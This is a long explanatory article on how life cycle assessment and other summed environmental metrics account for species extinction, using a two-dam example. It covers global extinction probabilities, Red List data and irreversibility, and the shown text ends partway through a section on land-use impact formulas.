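# Species extinction in summed environmental metrics, and planetary boundaries as an alternative

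## Species loss, impact metrics and the disagreement between them

Environmental assessment estimates how much harm a project, product or policy does to nature and people. Many assessments combine several harms into one total, called an aggregate metric, so that less of one harm can offset more of another. Such totals make options easy to compare. Extinction, the death of the last member of a species anywhere, fits badly into them because no later gain brings the species back. Ecologists, economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether to do anything different and, if so, what.

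### Two dams

Suppose a government must build one of two dams. The lowland dam would alter 100 square kilometres of river and floodplain and drive out a fifth of the species there. These species are all common in neighbouring rivers and would return when the dam was removed after 50 years. The mountain dam would flood one square kilometre of springs and drive out half the species there. All but one of them would also return after 50 years, but a snail that lives nowhere else would go extinct.

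A common way to score this sort of damage is to multiply the share of species lost, which assessors call the potentially disappeared fraction (PDF), by the area and the number of years. The lowland dam scores 0.2 × 100 × 50 = 1,000, and the mountain dam scores 0.5 × 1 × 50 = 25. By this measure the lowland dam is forty times worse, and the snail barely affects the result.

The analyst could then add a penalty for every species that dies out worldwide. At 100 points per species, the mountain dam scores 125 and still looks far better than the lowland dam. At 2,000 points, it scores 2,025 and looks twice as bad. The ranking flips at 975 points, and measuring the valleys cannot show whether the penalty should be above or below that.

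Even with the charge at 2,000, a developer could cancel the mountain dam's whole score by bringing back a fifth of the species across about 200 square kilometres somewhere else for 50 years, even though the snail would still be gone.

The figures are made up, but something similar happened to a real snail, *Travunijana tribunicae*. It lived in underground springs in Bosnia and Herzegovina that now lie beneath an artificial reservoir. Fräßdorf (2026), in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, reports that nobody has recorded the snail since the reservoir was created in 1967. Biologists cannot be certain that it is extinct, because a few snails might survive in groundwater that no one can reach.

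### From an emission to a damage score

Life cycle assessment (LCA), the most systematic of the adding-up methods, totals the environmental effects of a product or service from raw materials to disposal. *Critical review of methods and models for biodiversity impact assessment* (Damiani, Sinkko and colleagues, 2023) sets out its vocabulary. A reservoir's methane can illustrate how the steps fit together.

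The analysis starts with an inventory of what goes into and comes out of the system. Suppose the analyst finds that a dam releases 1,000 kilograms of methane from rotting, flooded vegetation for each gigawatt-hour of electricity.

The next step, characterization, converts different emissions into a common unit. Over a century, a kilogram of methane warms the planet about as much as 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so 1,000 kilograms of methane counts as 30,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 30 is a characterization factor, a number that converts one unit of emission or resource use into units of harm. Practitioners call a result at this stage a midpoint because it sits partway along the chain from the emission to the outcome people care about.

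The damage step converts the impact into an endpoint such as species loss. A species-year means one species missing for one year. With a damage factor of three billionths of a species-year per kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent, the methane causes 0.00009 species-years of damage. Both factors are round numbers close to those in ReCiPe 2016, a widely used method.

Some analysts stop there and report ecosystem damage and damage to human health side by side. Others take an optional last step, weighting, which combines the two into a single score. If the analyst values a species-year at a million points, the methane's ecosystem damage comes to 90 points, and a design change that prevents 90 points' worth of human illness cancels it in the score. Better data could correct the earlier factors, which come from models of the atmosphere and of ecosystems, but the million is a judgement about importance.

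The models also have many gaps. Damiani and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed 64 methods for assessing effects on biodiversity and examined 23 closely. They looked at how many pressures, ecosystems, groups of species and aspects of biodiversity each method covered, and found that none did well on all four.

### Local loss and extinction

A species-year in such a score usually represents the loss of a species from one place while it survives elsewhere. A species can recover even from severe local loss. Foxes and cats that settlers introduced to Australia had reduced the numbat, a small marsupial, to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s. It now occupies about 0.04% of its original range, but Fräßdorf reports that predator control and captive breeding have raised its numbers to between 2,000 and 3,000.

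Whether a few captive animals breed can determine which of the two kinds of loss occurs. Hunters wiped out the wild Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in the 1970s. Breeders released captive animals, and more than 1,200 adults now live in four countries, according to the Swiss magazine Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). Parreys' thermal snail lived only in a warm Romanian lake, which groundwater pumping almost emptied in 2014. Biologists had collected some snails in time but could not get them to breed, and the last one died in June 2016.

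Both losses matter, for somewhat different reasons. Damiani and colleagues adopt an earlier recommendation that LCA should capture both how well ecosystems function, which depends heavily on the species that are abundant in a place, and irreversible extinctions worldwide. They accept species abundance as a guide to how ecosystems function. For extinctions, they accept methods that estimate losses in each region and combine them into a global result, though they say these methods only approximate extinction. A method can therefore measure the lowland dam's effects quite well but miss nearly all of what is special about the mountain dam.

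### How biologists record extinction

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) is the standard record of extinction risk. Assessors place each species in a category using evidence such as falling numbers and shrinking range. From safest to worst, the categories are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. "Threatened" covers Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Assessors label a species Data Deficient when too little is known about it. The Bosnian snail is Critically Endangered with the tag "possibly extinct".

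Mistakes in listing extinctions happen in both directions. IUCN had listed a Californian horse fly as extinct, but someone found it again in 2023, and IUCN now lists it as Data Deficient.

Biologists measure the rate of extinction in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). At 1 E/MSY, one species would die out each year among a million species, or every thousand years among a thousand species. The unit lets researchers compare groups of different sizes over different periods.

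*Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports 236 extinctions since 1500 among land vertebrates that live only on islands, or 3.12% of those species. That implies about 7,560 species and, over 525 years, about 4 million species-years, which gives a rough rate of 59 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Among all other land vertebrates, the paper reports 72 extinctions, or 0.30%, which implies about 24,000 species, 12.6 million species-years and a rate near 6 E/MSY. The combined rate for both groups is about 19 E/MSY.

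That figure is probably too low, because it treats every species as if naturalists had been watching it since 1500. They described most species much later and would have missed many earlier extinctions. Three of the Australian marsupials that IUCN listed as extinct in July 2026 had no scientific description until 2023.

How alarming a rate of 19 E/MSY is depends on the natural rate, and estimates of that differ widely. In 2015 De Vos and colleagues put it at about 0.1 E/MSY, while Ceballos and colleagues used 2 for mammals. The recorded rate for land vertebrates is therefore somewhere between nine and 190 times the natural rate. Damiani and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, say species are now dying out 10 to 100 times faster than at any time in the past 10 million years. This claim is stronger than it may seem, because they compare today's rate with the highest past rate, while most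 other comparisons use the average.

### The current figures

The latest Red List, dated 3 December 2026, covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 are threatened (Nitnaware, 2026, *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*). The earlier rows in the table come from Fräßdorf, IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) and the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019).

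| Red List edition | Species assessed | Threatened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 105,732 | 28,338 | 27% |
| October 2025 | 172,620 | 48,646 | 28% |
| July 2026 | 175,909 | 49,505 | 28% |
| December 2026 | 180,090 | 50,633 | 28% |

The number of species listed as threatened has risen by nearly 80% since 2019, but the share of assessed species that are threatened has hardly changed. Most of the rise comes from assessing more species, so the growing count is not a measure of worsening conditions.

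The 28% also should not be applied to all life, because assessors have covered only about 7% of described species, with a bias towards land animals and forests. *IUCN Red List*, a guide from Greece's environment agency, NECCA, says IUCN gives no worldwide estimate for that reason. Our World in Data's *Number of species threatened with extinction* (2025) says the count of threatened species is probably a significant underestimate, particularly for insects, plants and fungi. The well-known figure of one million threatened species is an extrapolation intended to account for unassessed species.

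Documented extinctions are far fewer. The World Economic Forum gave 873 since 1500 in the 2019 list, and *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025) puts the total at 935 by October 2025. Both figures are minimums and depend heavily on where people look. The first global assessment of freshwater molluscs, in December 2026, found that about 4% of the 5,586 species are already extinct, compared with 0.4% of other freshwater animals. That is more than 200 species of clams, mussels and snails, which get little public attention.

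### Have extinctions slowed?

In 2025 Kristen Saban and John Wiens published *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, an analysis of 912 plant and animal extinctions over the past 500 years. According to Butler Nature's *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us* (2025), losses rose through the 19th and early 20th centuries and then fell, and rates for vertebrates, arthropods and plants have generally slowed over the past century. Wiens and Saban found a similar result for genera, which are groups of closely related species, in a companion study, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. That study responded to Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who had found that losses of genera were accelerating rapidly and might bring down civilization.

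The disagreement is partly about which groups of species were studied. Ceballos and Ehrlich studied only four-limbed vertebrates, about 2% of known species, and found many lost genera among birds and mammals. Wiens and Saban also found many among birds and mammals, but they looked at fishes, arthropods, molluscs and plants as well, and found that each of these groups had lost less than 1% of its genera.

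Extinctions take a long time to get into the records, so recent decades will look better in the data than they were. The slender-billed curlew was last recorded in 1995, and IUCN confirmed its extinction in 2025. Of the 15 animals that IUCN newly listed as extinct in July 2026, only Parreys' thermal snail is known to have survived into this century. This delay probably doesn't explain the whole recent slowdown, though, because late listings add to the older decades too. At least seven of those 15 animals have no record after 1950. Extinctions in well-studied groups have probably slowed since the early 20th century. For insects and other groups that few people monitor, the records can't show whether there has been a slowdown.

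A past slowdown in extinctions is also weak evidence about future rates. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* explains that invasive species on islands caused most past losses, whereas the main threat today is habitat destruction. Saban and Wiens use this difference to criticize forecasts of mass extinction that assume past rates will continue. But it is equally a reason not to assume the slowdown will continue, and some of the slowdown may be due to conservation work that could stop.

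Both sides treat species loss as a real problem. In Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025), Saban objects that comparing the present to an asteroid strike makes the problem look insurmountable. The ecologist Stuart Pimm co-wrote the 1995 review behind the popular claim that species are dying out a thousand times faster than they should. In the Rewilding Institute's *Tales of Earthly Doom and Catastrophe?* (2026), he calls biodiversity loss "real and serious" but says the data do not support claims of global collapse.

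### Three responses to extinction

One response is to include extinction in the total. LCA researchers use factors such as the global extinction probability (GEP), which converts regional species loss into an estimated contribution to global extinction. Economists put a price on the loss. The snail's extinction then raises the mountain dam's impact score or estimated cost, but the government still compares the two dams by their totals, so a large enough benefit could justify the extinction.

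Another option is a law that bars public agencies from any project likely to wipe out a species, whatever the project's benefits. The government would then reject the mountain dam before calculating any scores, and use ordinary assessment only to decide whether and how to build the lowland dam. Lawmakers would have to specify how likely an extinction must be for the ban to apply, and whether anyone may grant exceptions.

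The remaining response is to limit species loss. A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on human change to one Earth system process, set on the cautious side of rising risk. One version for biodiversity is a maximum extinction rate in E/MSY. The limit implies a budget, which is the harm that may still occur without exceeding the limit. The snail's extinction would use up part of the world's budget, and cleaner air or a restored wetland elsewhere would not restore that part. Whether the government could still build the mountain dam would depend on how much of the budget was left and who had a claim to it.

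## How life cycle assessment adds up species losses

Most LCA scores for damage to nature start from the potentially disappeared fraction of species (PDF). If a valley would naturally hold 200 plant species, and the model predicts that only 150 could live there once it is farmland, the PDF is 0.25. The PDF measures the share of species lost but not which species they are, and this causes much of the difficulty in accounting for extinction.

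### From a fraction to a species-year

The two dams' scores of 1,000 and 25 are this fraction multiplied by area and time, so their unit is PDF·km²·yr. Analysts use PDF·m²·yr for smaller sites.

Different events can produce the same score. Bromwich, White and colleagues give three interpretations of 10 PDF·m²·yr in *Navigating uncertainty in LCA-based approaches to biodiversity footprinting*. A tenth of the species could be missing from 100 square metres for a year, all of them could be missing from 10 square metres for a year, or a tenth could be missing from 10 square metres for ten years.

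ReCiPe converts this figure into species-years (species·yr) by multiplying it by an average density of species, with separate densities for land, fresh water and sea. The density for land is about 0.015 species per square kilometre, or about 1.6 million known land species divided by about 108 million square kilometres. This is far below the hundreds of species found in a real square kilometre of meadow because the calculation spreads each species over all the world's land. If every land species vanished for a year, the total would be 1.6 million species-years, one for each species.

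At that density, the calculated loss is 15 species-years for the lowland dam and 0.375 for the mountain dam. The ratio is still forty to one because the density is the same everywhere, but only the mountain dam causes an extinction, that of the snail.

Newer methods often use PDF·yr, without the area. The fraction then refers to all the species of a region or of the world, and the calculation already includes the area. According to *Environmental impacts from European food consumption can be reduced with carbon pricing*, a global PDF of 0 for a single species means no human impact, and 1 means the species is extinct.

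### Putting different pressures in one unit

Researchers can compare a kilogram of pesticide with a hectare of farmland by estimating what share of species each would remove. Avila-Ortega, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for biodiversity impacts of consumption and production*, reviewed 154 works and found that impact assessment relies on three main ecological relationships, one each for land, water flow and pollution.

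For land, it is the species–area relationship, the observation that larger habitats hold more species:

share of species lost = 1 − (habitat left ÷ original habitat)^z

With z at 0.25, a typical value, losing half the habitat removes 16% of the species and losing nine tenths removes 44%. The curve gets steeper as habitat runs out. *Biodiversity Impact Assessment Considering Land Use Intensities and Fragmentation* (Scherer, Rosa and colleagues, 2023) refined this calculation by estimating how well each group of species copes with each kind of land use and how well the remaining patches connect.

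To get a factor per square metre, an analyst can either average the total loss over all the land in use or take the slope of the curve at its present point. The second approach gives global losses more than twice as high overall and almost ten times as high for birds. Both approaches are valid, the average for assigning responsibility for the damage so far and the slope for estimating the effect of one more field.

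Rivers with more flow tend to hold more fish species, so for water use, researchers estimate how many species a river would lose if a factory took some of its water. For pollution, they fit a curve to the concentrations that harmed each of several species in toxicity tests, then read off the share of species that a given concentration would affect.

The calculation for climate change has more steps. Teutloff, Dorber and colleagues (2026), in *Sea Level Rise Damages on Ecosystem Quality*, estimated the species losses that greenhouse gases cause by flooding coasts. They first estimated how much warming a kilogram of gas causes over 85 years, then how far that warming raises the sea and how much land it floods. They used the species–area relationship to estimate regional losses from the flooding, then converted these into global losses. The result is 9.12×10⁻¹⁹ PDF·yr for a kilogram of carbon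 dioxide and 1.08×10⁻¹⁷ for a kilogram of methane, about twelve times as much. The direct effects of higher temperatures on land species are roughly a hundred times larger than these effects of sea level rise.

Bromwich and colleagues explain that, for climate change, ReCiPe's developers used a 2015 analysis that predicted extinction for 2.8% of species at current warming and 15.7% at 4.3°C. The developers drew a straight line between the two figures, although the analysis had found that extinction risk accelerates as the world warms.

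The analyst adds up the PDF scores for every pressure. Suppose farming and pollution would each remove 30% of a region's species. The sum is 60%. If the two act independently, the true loss is 51%, and if both remove the same sensitive species, it is 30%. It could also exceed 60% if farming leaves the surviving species too weak to withstand the pollution. Teutloff and colleagues acknowledge that adding sea level rise to direct warming counts some damage twice, because warming can't harm land animals where the land is already under water. They recommend adding them anyway. That seems reasonable when one term is about 1% of the other, but it is a poor argument for adding two large terms.

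### Global extinction probabilities

None of this separates local loss from extinction. The main tool for that is the global extinction probability (GEP). Verones, Kuipers and colleagues (2022), in *Global extinction probabilities of terrestrial, freshwater, and marine species groups*, calculate it separately for each group, such as mammals or freshwater fish:

GEP of region j = Σₛ (TLₛ × rₛⱼ) ÷ Σₛ TLₛ

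rₛⱼ = Σ(A × O) over the map cells in region j ÷ Σ(A × O) over all map cells

- s stands for a species in the group, and Σₛ means adding up over all of them.
- A is the area of a map cell that the species occupies.
- O is the certainty that it lives there: 1 if it is known to, 0.5 if it probably or possibly does, 0.1 if it is possibly extinct there, and 0 if it is extinct there or its presence is uncertain.
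- r is the resulting share of the species' range that lies in the region.
- TL is a threat weight taken from the Red List: 1 for Least Concern, 2 for Near Threatened, 4 for Vulnerable, 6 for Endangered, 8 for Critically Endangered and 0 for Extinct. Data Deficient species get 2.

A region therefore has a high GEP if it contains most of the range of many threatened species. The GEPs of all regions add up to one for each group, so losing every species everywhere gives a total of one. The analyst multiplies the regional PDF by the region's GEP to get the global loss.

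The certainty term moves weight between the places where a species might live, but it can't lower the species' total weight. If a snail is possibly extinct throughout its range, the 0.1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the snail keeps its full weight of 8.

Species classed as Extinct in the Wild get a weight of zero, as Extinct species do. When the Arabian oryx survived only in captivity, it would therefore have added nothing to the score for destroying the desert it later returned to.

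The calculation covers 98,212 species, more than twice as many as the 2019 version. That total probably counts many animals twice. It includes 7,081 amphibian species under land and 4,680 under fresh water, but biologists know of far fewer than 11,761.

GEPs may not capture the loss of the mountain snail, although they should. Analysts usually apply them to a whole country, river basin or ecoregion (an area with similar climate and wildlife). Models such as the one by Teutloff and colleagues also assume that species are spread evenly within each type of land in an ecoregion. If the dam floods one square kilometre of a 50,000-square-kilometre ecoregion, the model predicts a tiny loss across the region's species and leaves out the complete loss of one of them.

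Suppose the two dams' regions are equally large and the local losses keep their ratio of forty to one. The mountain dam then scores worse only if its region's GEP is more than forty times the other's. This could happen, since GEPs vary by several orders of magnitude. But it would be because the mountains as a whole have many rare species, and the score would be the same if the developer moved the dam to a mountain valley without the snail.

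### A square metre of Lithuania

Verones and colleagues show how easily the calculation can go wrong. They calculate how flooding one square metre of natural land in Lithuania would affect mammals. The country contains parts of two ecoregions, and the flooding would remove 1.49×10⁻¹² of the mammal species in one or 1.69×10⁻¹² in the other.

An analyst can average those two figures by area and then multiply by Lithuania's own GEP of 0.0000413, which gives 6.44×10⁻¹⁷ PDF per square metre. Multiplying each figure by its own ecoregion's GEP (0.00062 and 0.001049, respectively) and then averaging gives 1.21×10⁻¹⁵, nearly 19 times as much. The paper calls the second order wrong because the GEPs would no longer add up to one worldwide.

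The case for the first order is weaker than it looks, because the local figures are fractions of the species in the whole ecoregion and so belong with the ecoregion's GEP. That GEP is larger because the ecoregions extend far beyond Lithuania. If ten identical countries shared one ecoregion, each would have a tenth of its GEP. Under the recommended order, flooding a square metre would then score a tenth as much as it would if the ecoregion lay within one country.

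A year later, Scherer and colleagues calculated country-level factors by multiplying each ecoregion's figure by its GEP and then averaging, the order the 2022 paper calls wrong. Seven of the nine authors had also worked on the 2022 paper. Anyone comparing national scores from different studies should check the order of calculation in each study.

### A world with two species

To see what happens to GEPs when a species dies out, imagine a world with two regions and two species. A Critically Endangered frog, with a weight of 8, lives only in region 1. A common frog, with a weight of 1, has half its range in each region.

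Region 1 has a GEP of (8 + 0.5) ÷ 9, or 0.94, and region 2 has a GEP of 0.5 ÷ 9, or 0.06. If the rare frog dies out, its weight falls to zero and both GEPs become 0.5, because only the common frog remains in the formula. Damage that removes a given share of the species in region 1 then scores about half as much as before, and equal damage in region 2 scores nine times as much as before.

This makes sense as a guide to the next project, since region 1 no longer contains anything irreplaceable, but it is perverse as a record of harm. A company that operates in region 1 and updates its factors every year could report a smaller footprint after the extinction without changing its operations. It could avoid this by keeping the old factors for comparisons over time and listing extinctions separately.

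The GEP also can't distinguish between an extinction and a local loss within a region, even when no species has died out yet, because it is assigned to the region rather than to each species. Driving the rare frog out of region 1 makes it extinct. This removes half the region's species and scores 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47. Driving out the common frog also removes half the region's species and scores 0.47, although it survives in the neighboring region.

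### Comparison with the Red List Index

The Red List Index treats extinction quite differently. It tracks how the status of a group of species changes over time, and Stuart Butchart and colleagues published its current formula in 2007:

index = 1 − (sum of all species' weights ÷ (5 × number of species))

The index is 1 if every species is Least Concern and 0 if every species is extinct. The table compares its weights with those Verones and colleagues use and with two alternatives they considered.

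| Red List category | Red List Index | GEP, as used | GEP, linear | GEP, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Near Threatened | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Vulnerable | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Endangered | 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Critically Endangered | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Extinct | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data Deficient | left out | 2 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

In the two-frog world, the index starts at 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 and falls to 0.5 when the rare frog dies out. The index improves on the GEP because it counts the extinction permanently. But the step from Critically Endangered to Extinct is only one fifth of the scale, the same as the step from Least Concern to Near Threatened. In an index of 10,000 species, one such extinction lowers the index by 0.00002, and one Near Threatened species that recovers to Least Concern cancels the drop.

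In 2004 Butchart's team also considered using weights tied to extinction risk instead of equal steps: 0.0005 for Near Threatened, 0.5 for Critically Endangered and 1 for Extinct. The step from Critically Endangered to Extinct would then span half the scale, and a thousand recoveries from Near Threatened to Least Concern would be needed to cancel one extinction.

The choice of weights matters for GEPs too. Verones and colleagues call the conversion arbitrary and picked their scale as a middle ground. They say the map of high and low GEPs looks much the same whichever scale is used, with stronger contrasts under the logarithmic one. In the two-frog world, region 2's GEP is 0.08 on the linear scale and 0.00005 on the logarithmic one, a difference of more than 1,600 times. Both scales rank the two regions in the same order, but the amount of damage in region 2 that would justify sparing region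 1 depends heavily on the scale.

### Trade-offs and omissions

In any of these totals, many small losses can equal one extinction. If one species in a group of 10,000 dies out, the true global loss is 0.0001 of the group. A region with a GEP of 0.01 that loses 1% of its species also scores 0.0001, even if all of those species are thriving elsewhere. The two losses count equally over a fixed period, though how many years to count for a permanent loss is a further problem.

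Averaging across groups makes losing a species in one group count more than losing a species in another, which few readers of a score would notice. Scherer and colleagues give plants half the total weight and divide the other half equally among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Their data cover nearly 27,000 plant species, which stand in for about 308,000 known ones. Roughly 5,700 mammal species share an eighth of the weight, so losing one mammal species counts about 13 times as much as losing one plant species. Teutloff and colleagues instead give each of the five groups a fifth of the weight, so how much a plant species counts relative to a mammal species depends on whether the plant loses its habitat to a farm or to the sea.

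The total leaves out much of biodiversity. Avila-Ortega and colleagues found that no metric captured genetic diversity adequately and that only 16% of the works dealt with functional diversity, the range of jobs that species do in an ecosystem. The only insects in the GEPs are 3,800 dragonflies and damselflies, and soil organisms are absent. Better-known groups probably don't represent the rest as well as assessors hope. Scherer and colleagues found that land-use factors for different vertebrate groups correlate strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.87) but only weakly with those for plants (0.21 to 0.38), so vertebrates are probably a poor guide to beetles as well.

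PDF also doesn't count declines that stop short of local disappearance. If every species in a wetland falls to a tenth of its former numbers, the PDF is zero. Marques, Vezzani and Schipper (2026), in *Deriving impact factors from the GLOBIO model to support the impact assessment*, criticize methods that rely on PDF alone and offer country-level factors that use mean species abundance. On that measure, an intact community scores 1 and the depleted wetland would score about 0.1. This fills a gap in measuring how ecosystems function, but an abundance score provides even less information than a PDF about whether a species survives anywhere else.

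According to Bromwich and colleagues, most methods cover land use, climate change, pollution and water use, but leave out invasive species and overexploitation such as overfishing. This is a serious omission for a measure of extinction, since invasive species on islands caused most of the extinctions on record. *What Is the Impact of Accidentally Transporting Terrestrial Alien Species* partly fills this gap with a model that covers mammals, birds and amphibians. Its definition of PDF counts a species threatened by invaders, such as a Vulnerable bird, as much as an extinct one, on the reasoning that threatened species will eventually disappear if nothing changes.

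### The developers' reply

Developers of these methods know that a PDF is not a count of extinctions, and Teutloff and colleagues say so. Scherer and colleagues describe their scores as potential long-run losses if the land use continues. Their factors imply that all the land people were using in 2015 puts almost 16% of land plants and vertebrates at risk of eventual extinction. On this view, a score expresses added risk, and it makes sense to add up risks. If 100 species each face an extra 1% chance of extinction, one more of them will die out on average.

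Despite their name, GEPs aren't probabilities. If they were, the argument would be strong. One of IUCN's criteria for Critically Endangered is at least a 50% chance of extinction within ten years or three generations, and the matching criterion for Vulnerable is at least 10% within a century. Using the ten-year period, the yearly risks implied by these thresholds differ by a factor of about 60, while the GEP weights for the two categories differ by a factor of two.

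GEPs also treat every part of a species' range alike, so losing the first 1% counts the same as losing the last. A newer measure called LIFE comes closer to a real probability. *LIFE* estimates each species' chance of extinction over 100 years from how much of its original habitat remains. The relationship is curved so that the same loss counts more for species that have already lost a lot. If the chance of survival follows the same kind of curve as the species–area relationship, with an exponent of 0.25, losing the first 1% of habitat lowers that chance by 0.25 percentage points and losing the last 1% lowers it by 32. LIFE currently covers only changes in habitat because nobody has mapped the other pressures well enough worldwide.

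The developers, Verones and colleagues, also recommend reporting regional and global results side by side whenever possible, and separating the results for land, fresh water and sea. This is good advice, and it implies that a single total isn't enough. But it doesn't solve the problem of the two frogs, because the global figure is itself a sum that mixes local losses with extinctions.

### The UN-hosted method

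GLAM (Global Guidance for Life Cycle Impact Assessment) is the most ambitious attempt to standardize these methods. The Life Cycle Initiative, hosted by the UN Environment Programme, started the project in 2013, and more than 200 researchers have contributed. Version 1.0.2024.10 came out in October 2024. Willems and Schumacher report in *Important impact assessment developments of 2023 and 2024* that GLAM's ecosystem section covers climate change, land use, water consumption, toxic chemicals, acid pollution on land, excess nutrients in rivers and seas, and marine plastic.

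GLAM's main advance is consistency, because it applies GEPs to all these categories. Earlier methods often reported local losses for one pressure and something closer to global losses for another, so adding them together made little sense. The consistency is least useful for toxic chemicals, because the pollution models describe a generic world or an average continent, and Verones and colleagues say that comparisons with other pressures only work at continental scale. A pesticide that leaks into the snail's spring would get the same score as one that leaks into a river on the other side of the continent.

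Researchers are still extending the method. Teutloff and colleagues propose adding their sea level factors to its climate category. A team from Norway and the Netherlands has published factors for how dams fragment rivers, covering 7,369 fish species and 31,870 dams. Willems and Schumacher, in *Important impact assessment developments of 2025*, report that hydropower dams generally do more damage of this kind than irrigation dams. With factors like these, an assessment of the two dams could include fish that can no longer reach their breeding grounds, which a calculation of the flooded area misses.

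### How uncertain the scores are

Bromwich and colleagues divide the uncertainty into gaps in knowledge, vague language and the analyst's own decisions. Gaps in knowledge can be large. For example, ReCiPe's factor for phosphorus in fresh water comes from 186 studies, 142 of them in Europe or North America, yet analysts apply it worldwide. Vague language makes it hard to match a purchase to a category. A household's spending on coffee could go under beverages, food products or crops, and the estimated damage varies widely with the choice.

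Their best illustration is a chocolate cake, which they scored with four databases of emissions and resource use and two impact methods, ReCiPe and LC-IMPACT. All eight combinations gave different totals and divided the damage differently among the ingredients and the pressures.

Location also matters a great deal. When Scherer and colleagues tested which inputs most affect their global land-use factors, GEPs mattered most for amphibians and reptiles, and species' tolerance of different land uses mattered most for birds and mammals. For estimating harm to amphibians and reptiles, then, a farm's location is more important than what it grows, but companies often don't know where their ingredients come from.

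The usual checks on the scores are weak. Scherer and colleagues compared their predicted losses with the number of species that IUCN lists as threatened by land use. Their figures were lower for every group, by a factor of almost nine for amphibians and less than two for birds. They expected this, because not every threatened species will die out. The comparison can show that a method predicts far too many extinctions, as with an earlier one whose figure for birds exceeded the number threatened, but it can't show that a prediction is right.

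Published error ranges also tend to cover only part of the uncertainty. Teutloff and colleagues calculated ranges for different climate scenarios, but not for the GEPs, the elevation data or the species–area curve. Analysts sometimes leave out whatever is too uncertain. *From Farm to Flavor*, a 2026 study of the spice trade, counts the occupation of farmland but not the conversion of wild land into farmland, which is when a plant or snail with a tiny range is most likely to die out. The study omits conversion because the methods for it are too unreliable.

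These methods can also contain simple mistakes. *IMPACT World+* (2026), the January release of another well-known method, includes a warning from its developers about an error in the indicators for climate damage to marine ecosystems.

The scores can still be useful despite this much uncertainty. In most of the eight calculations for the cake, chocolate caused the largest share of the damage, mainly through land use and climate change. Bromwich and colleagues conclude that a company couldn't use such results alone to justify a biodiversity target, but would have good reason to find out where its chocolate comes from and what lives there.

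## What irreversibility means and what it does to a sum over time

The mountain dam's score of 25 treats every lost species as missing for 50 years, including the snail, which will never come back. The snail's absence has no finite length to enter in the sum, and LCA researchers disagree about which number to use instead.

### What people mean by "irreversible"

Some losses cannot be undone at any price or over any length of time. Others can be undone, but recovery would take longer than the period that matters to the decision. A third kind could be repaired within a few years, but nobody is willing to pay. Cost is the weakest reason for calling a loss irreversible, because prices and budgets change. A government that won't pay to restore a drained wetland now may pay for it later. The term "irreversible" is best kept for the first two kinds of loss.

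No existing technique can undo an extinction. Whether the loss of old-growth forest is irreversible depends on what counts as recovery. Koellner, de Baan and colleagues (2013), in *UNEP-SETAC guideline on global land use impact assessment on biodiversity*, cite rough estimates that old forests and peat bogs in the temperate zone need up to 1,000 years to regenerate completely. A tropical forest may regain its former number of species in 100 to 300 years, but regaining the species found only in that region takes about as long as recovery in the temperate zone, and is possible only if some survived nearby. A logging company with a 30-year lease would not see the forest recover by any of these measures. Even if the trees grow back, a beetle species that lived only in the old trees and died out cannot be brought back.

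A polluted lake can stay degraded long after the pollution stops. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands turned murky around 1970 because of excess phosphorus, and most of its underwater plants disappeared. They returned only in the 1990s, after phosphorus had dropped well below the level at which they had vanished. The delay happens because the plants that keep the water clear can't grow while it is murky. Managers who don't want to wait can often speed up recovery by paying to remove fish that stir up the mud.

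Some living species are already committed to extinction. For example, if goats eat every seedling of an island tree that lives for 400 years, the species will eventually die out if nothing changes. Removing the goats would save it, so the loss is not yet irreversible. *Environmental impacts from European food consumption can be reduced with carbon pricing* uses "committed" in the same conditional sense, for losses that will follow if current land use persists. Such delays seem to be common. In Europe, the share of species at risk today matches economic activity in the early or middle 20th century better than at the century's end. Delay gives conservationists time to act, but it also means that a count of recent extinctions leaves out those that people have already set in motion.

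### The "de-extinction" of 2025

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells, cloned the cells and used dogs as surrogate mothers. The company estimates that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA, which leaves about 12 million differences. IUCN's specialists on the dog family concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor ecological substitutes for them. The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, also described the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits.

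Spanish researchers had come closer in 2003, when a goat gave birth to a clone of the last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had gone extinct three years earlier. They used frozen cells from that last animal, but the clone died within minutes. Even a healthy clone would have been a female with no male of her kind to breed with.

Neither case makes extinction reversible today, but they suggest that a species with well-preserved cells and a close living relative might return one day. That is a reason to freeze tissue from threatened animals, but the chance of bringing a species back is a poor reason to let it die out. Hardly anyone has worked on cloning snails, and cloned snails would still need a spring to live in.

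### How LCA separates temporary from permanent harm

Koellner and colleagues wrote their guideline for the Life Cycle Initiative, which also runs GLAM. It divides the harm from using land into three parts:

- occupation impact = ΔQ × T × A
- transformation impact = 0.5 × ΔQ × t × A
- permanent impact = ΔQₚ × M × A

ΔQ is the temporary drop in ecosystem quality, such as the share of species lost, and A is the area. T is how long people use the land, and t is how long recovery takes afterwards. The guideline assumes that recovery follows a straight line, so the average loss during recovery is half the initial loss, which gives the factor of 0.5. ΔQₚ is the part of the drop that never recovers, and M is the modelling period, which the guideline sets at 500 years.

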